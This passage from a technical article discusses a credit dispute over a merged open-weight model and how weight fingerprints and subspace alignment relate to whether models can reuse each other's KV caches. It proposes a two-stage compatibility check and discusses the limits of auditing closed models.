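The admission establishes where the uploaded weights came from, but not whether the distilled model existed. The promise of a new upload was still on the card on 20 June. Both source models have Apache 2.0 licences, so IplanRIO was free to merge them. The complaint was about credit. Nex-AGI's contribution seems to have been substantial, since the original Qwen model scored 42 out of 100 in AkitaOnRails' own coding test and Nex-N2-Pro scored 83.

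Corrections don't reach every copy. One re-upload still had IplanRIO's original card, *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, which credits IplanRIO with developing the model. Another, tarruda's *Rio 3.5 Open 397B GGUF*, named both sources. Nex-AGI had itself faced a complaint that Hugging Face's family tree didn't show its model as a fine-tune of Qwen.

An ordinary fingerprint could not have resolved this dispute, because Rio, Nex and Qwen all belong to one lineage and every pair would probably have scored near 1. Their shared lineage also means that IplanRIO's omission makes little difference to anyone who wants to exchange caches. Rio is a merge of Nex and Qwen, so its weights lie between theirs and are closer to each of them than they are to each other.

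### From ancestry to compatibility

Pairs of sibling models with near-perfect fingerprint scores can differ widely in how well they use each other's caches. In the updates that Tao and colleagues tested, cache reuse broke between 0.5 and 78 percent of the receiver's correct lookups. The worst result was for Qwen3-30B-A3B and its Instruct-2507 version. Chen and colleagues didn't test that pair, but they found that Qwen3-4B and its Instruct version scored at least 0.998 on all four fingerprints.

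Chen and colleagues also use a finer measure, subspace alignment. It compares the 256 leading directions of each matrix in both models and scores how far the worst-aligned directions have rotated. A score of 1 means no rotation. Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version scored 0.81, while the two Qwen3-4B models scored 0.21. The low Qwen score fits the poor cache result for the larger Qwen pair.

However, rounding Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits gave a score of 0.36, though ordinary rounding usually changes a model's behaviour very little. The measure may be too sensitive to a few unimportant directions to predict compatibility. Nobody seems to have compared the scores with cache performance on the same pairs of models.

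A fingerprint can also miss a change of coordinates. Reordering a model's hidden coordinates doesn't change the size of any matrix, so Chen and colleagues' fingerprint would still be 1, even though the original and reordered models could no longer exchange hidden states.

The evidence therefore supports checking compatibility in two stages. This is a proposal, and it still needs testing as a complete procedure.

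In the first stage, the operator checks whether two models share an ancestor by comparing their weights using a fingerprint, then calculating the cosine between corresponding matrices in their original order. The operator can use the declared parents to choose which models to compare, but shouldn't let them decide the result.

| Fingerprint | Cosine in original order | Likely explanation | Next step |
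|---|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Near 1 | Siblings after ordinary post-training | Test the caches |
| High, but poorly tested | About 0.5 to 0.75 | Continued pretraining | Test the caches, with lower expectations |
| Near 1 | Near 0 | Someone reordered the coordinates | Realign the models, then test |
| Well below 1 | Near 0 | Probably no common ancestor | Use text or a translator |

**The second stage measures performance on a small set of transferred caches.** The questions should come from the intended task and use texts of the intended length. Some should require exact lookups, because general questions can miss damage. The receiver answers each question three times: from its own cache after saving and reloading it, from the sender's cache, and with no document. The first run reveals losses caused by the software, and the last shows whether the sender's cache helps.

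The operator then counts how many correct answers become wrong when the receiver uses the sender's cache. If none of 100 do, the true rate is probably below 3 percent. If 13 of 49 do, as in one of the DeepSeek updates, even this small test shows a serious problem. The operator could then recompute some layers or go back to text. The result applies only from this sender to this receiver, and the operator needs to test again after either model is updated.

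With only two models, an operator could go straight to the second stage. The first stage is more useful for a large collection. If 100 models belong to 20 lineages of five, only 400 of the 9,900 possible sender-receiver pairs are siblings. Filtering by lineage would sometimes reject a usable pair, such as Qwen3-4B reading Qwen3-8B's cache. The first stage also helps explain failures. If two models have nearly identical weights but do badly on the cache test, the operator should check token positions and software settings before rejecting the pair.

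### Closed models

An outsider can't run either stage on a closed model, because its owner provides neither the weights nor the cache. TRACE-Edge needs the model's probabilities for text the tester supplies, and many commercial services don't return them. An outsider can still test the text a model generates, but the provider's system prompt or filters can change the answers. Similar outputs, such as the near-identical errors of Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3, can raise suspicion but can't show whether two models share weights.

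A company could let a trusted auditor compare its weights with those of open models. Shang and colleagues assume such an authority, which can obtain both models' parameters. A company could also publish its size profiles, which for a 32-layer model are only 224 numbers and reveal very little about individual weights. But without an auditor, nobody outside the company could confirm that the numbers came from the model it runs.
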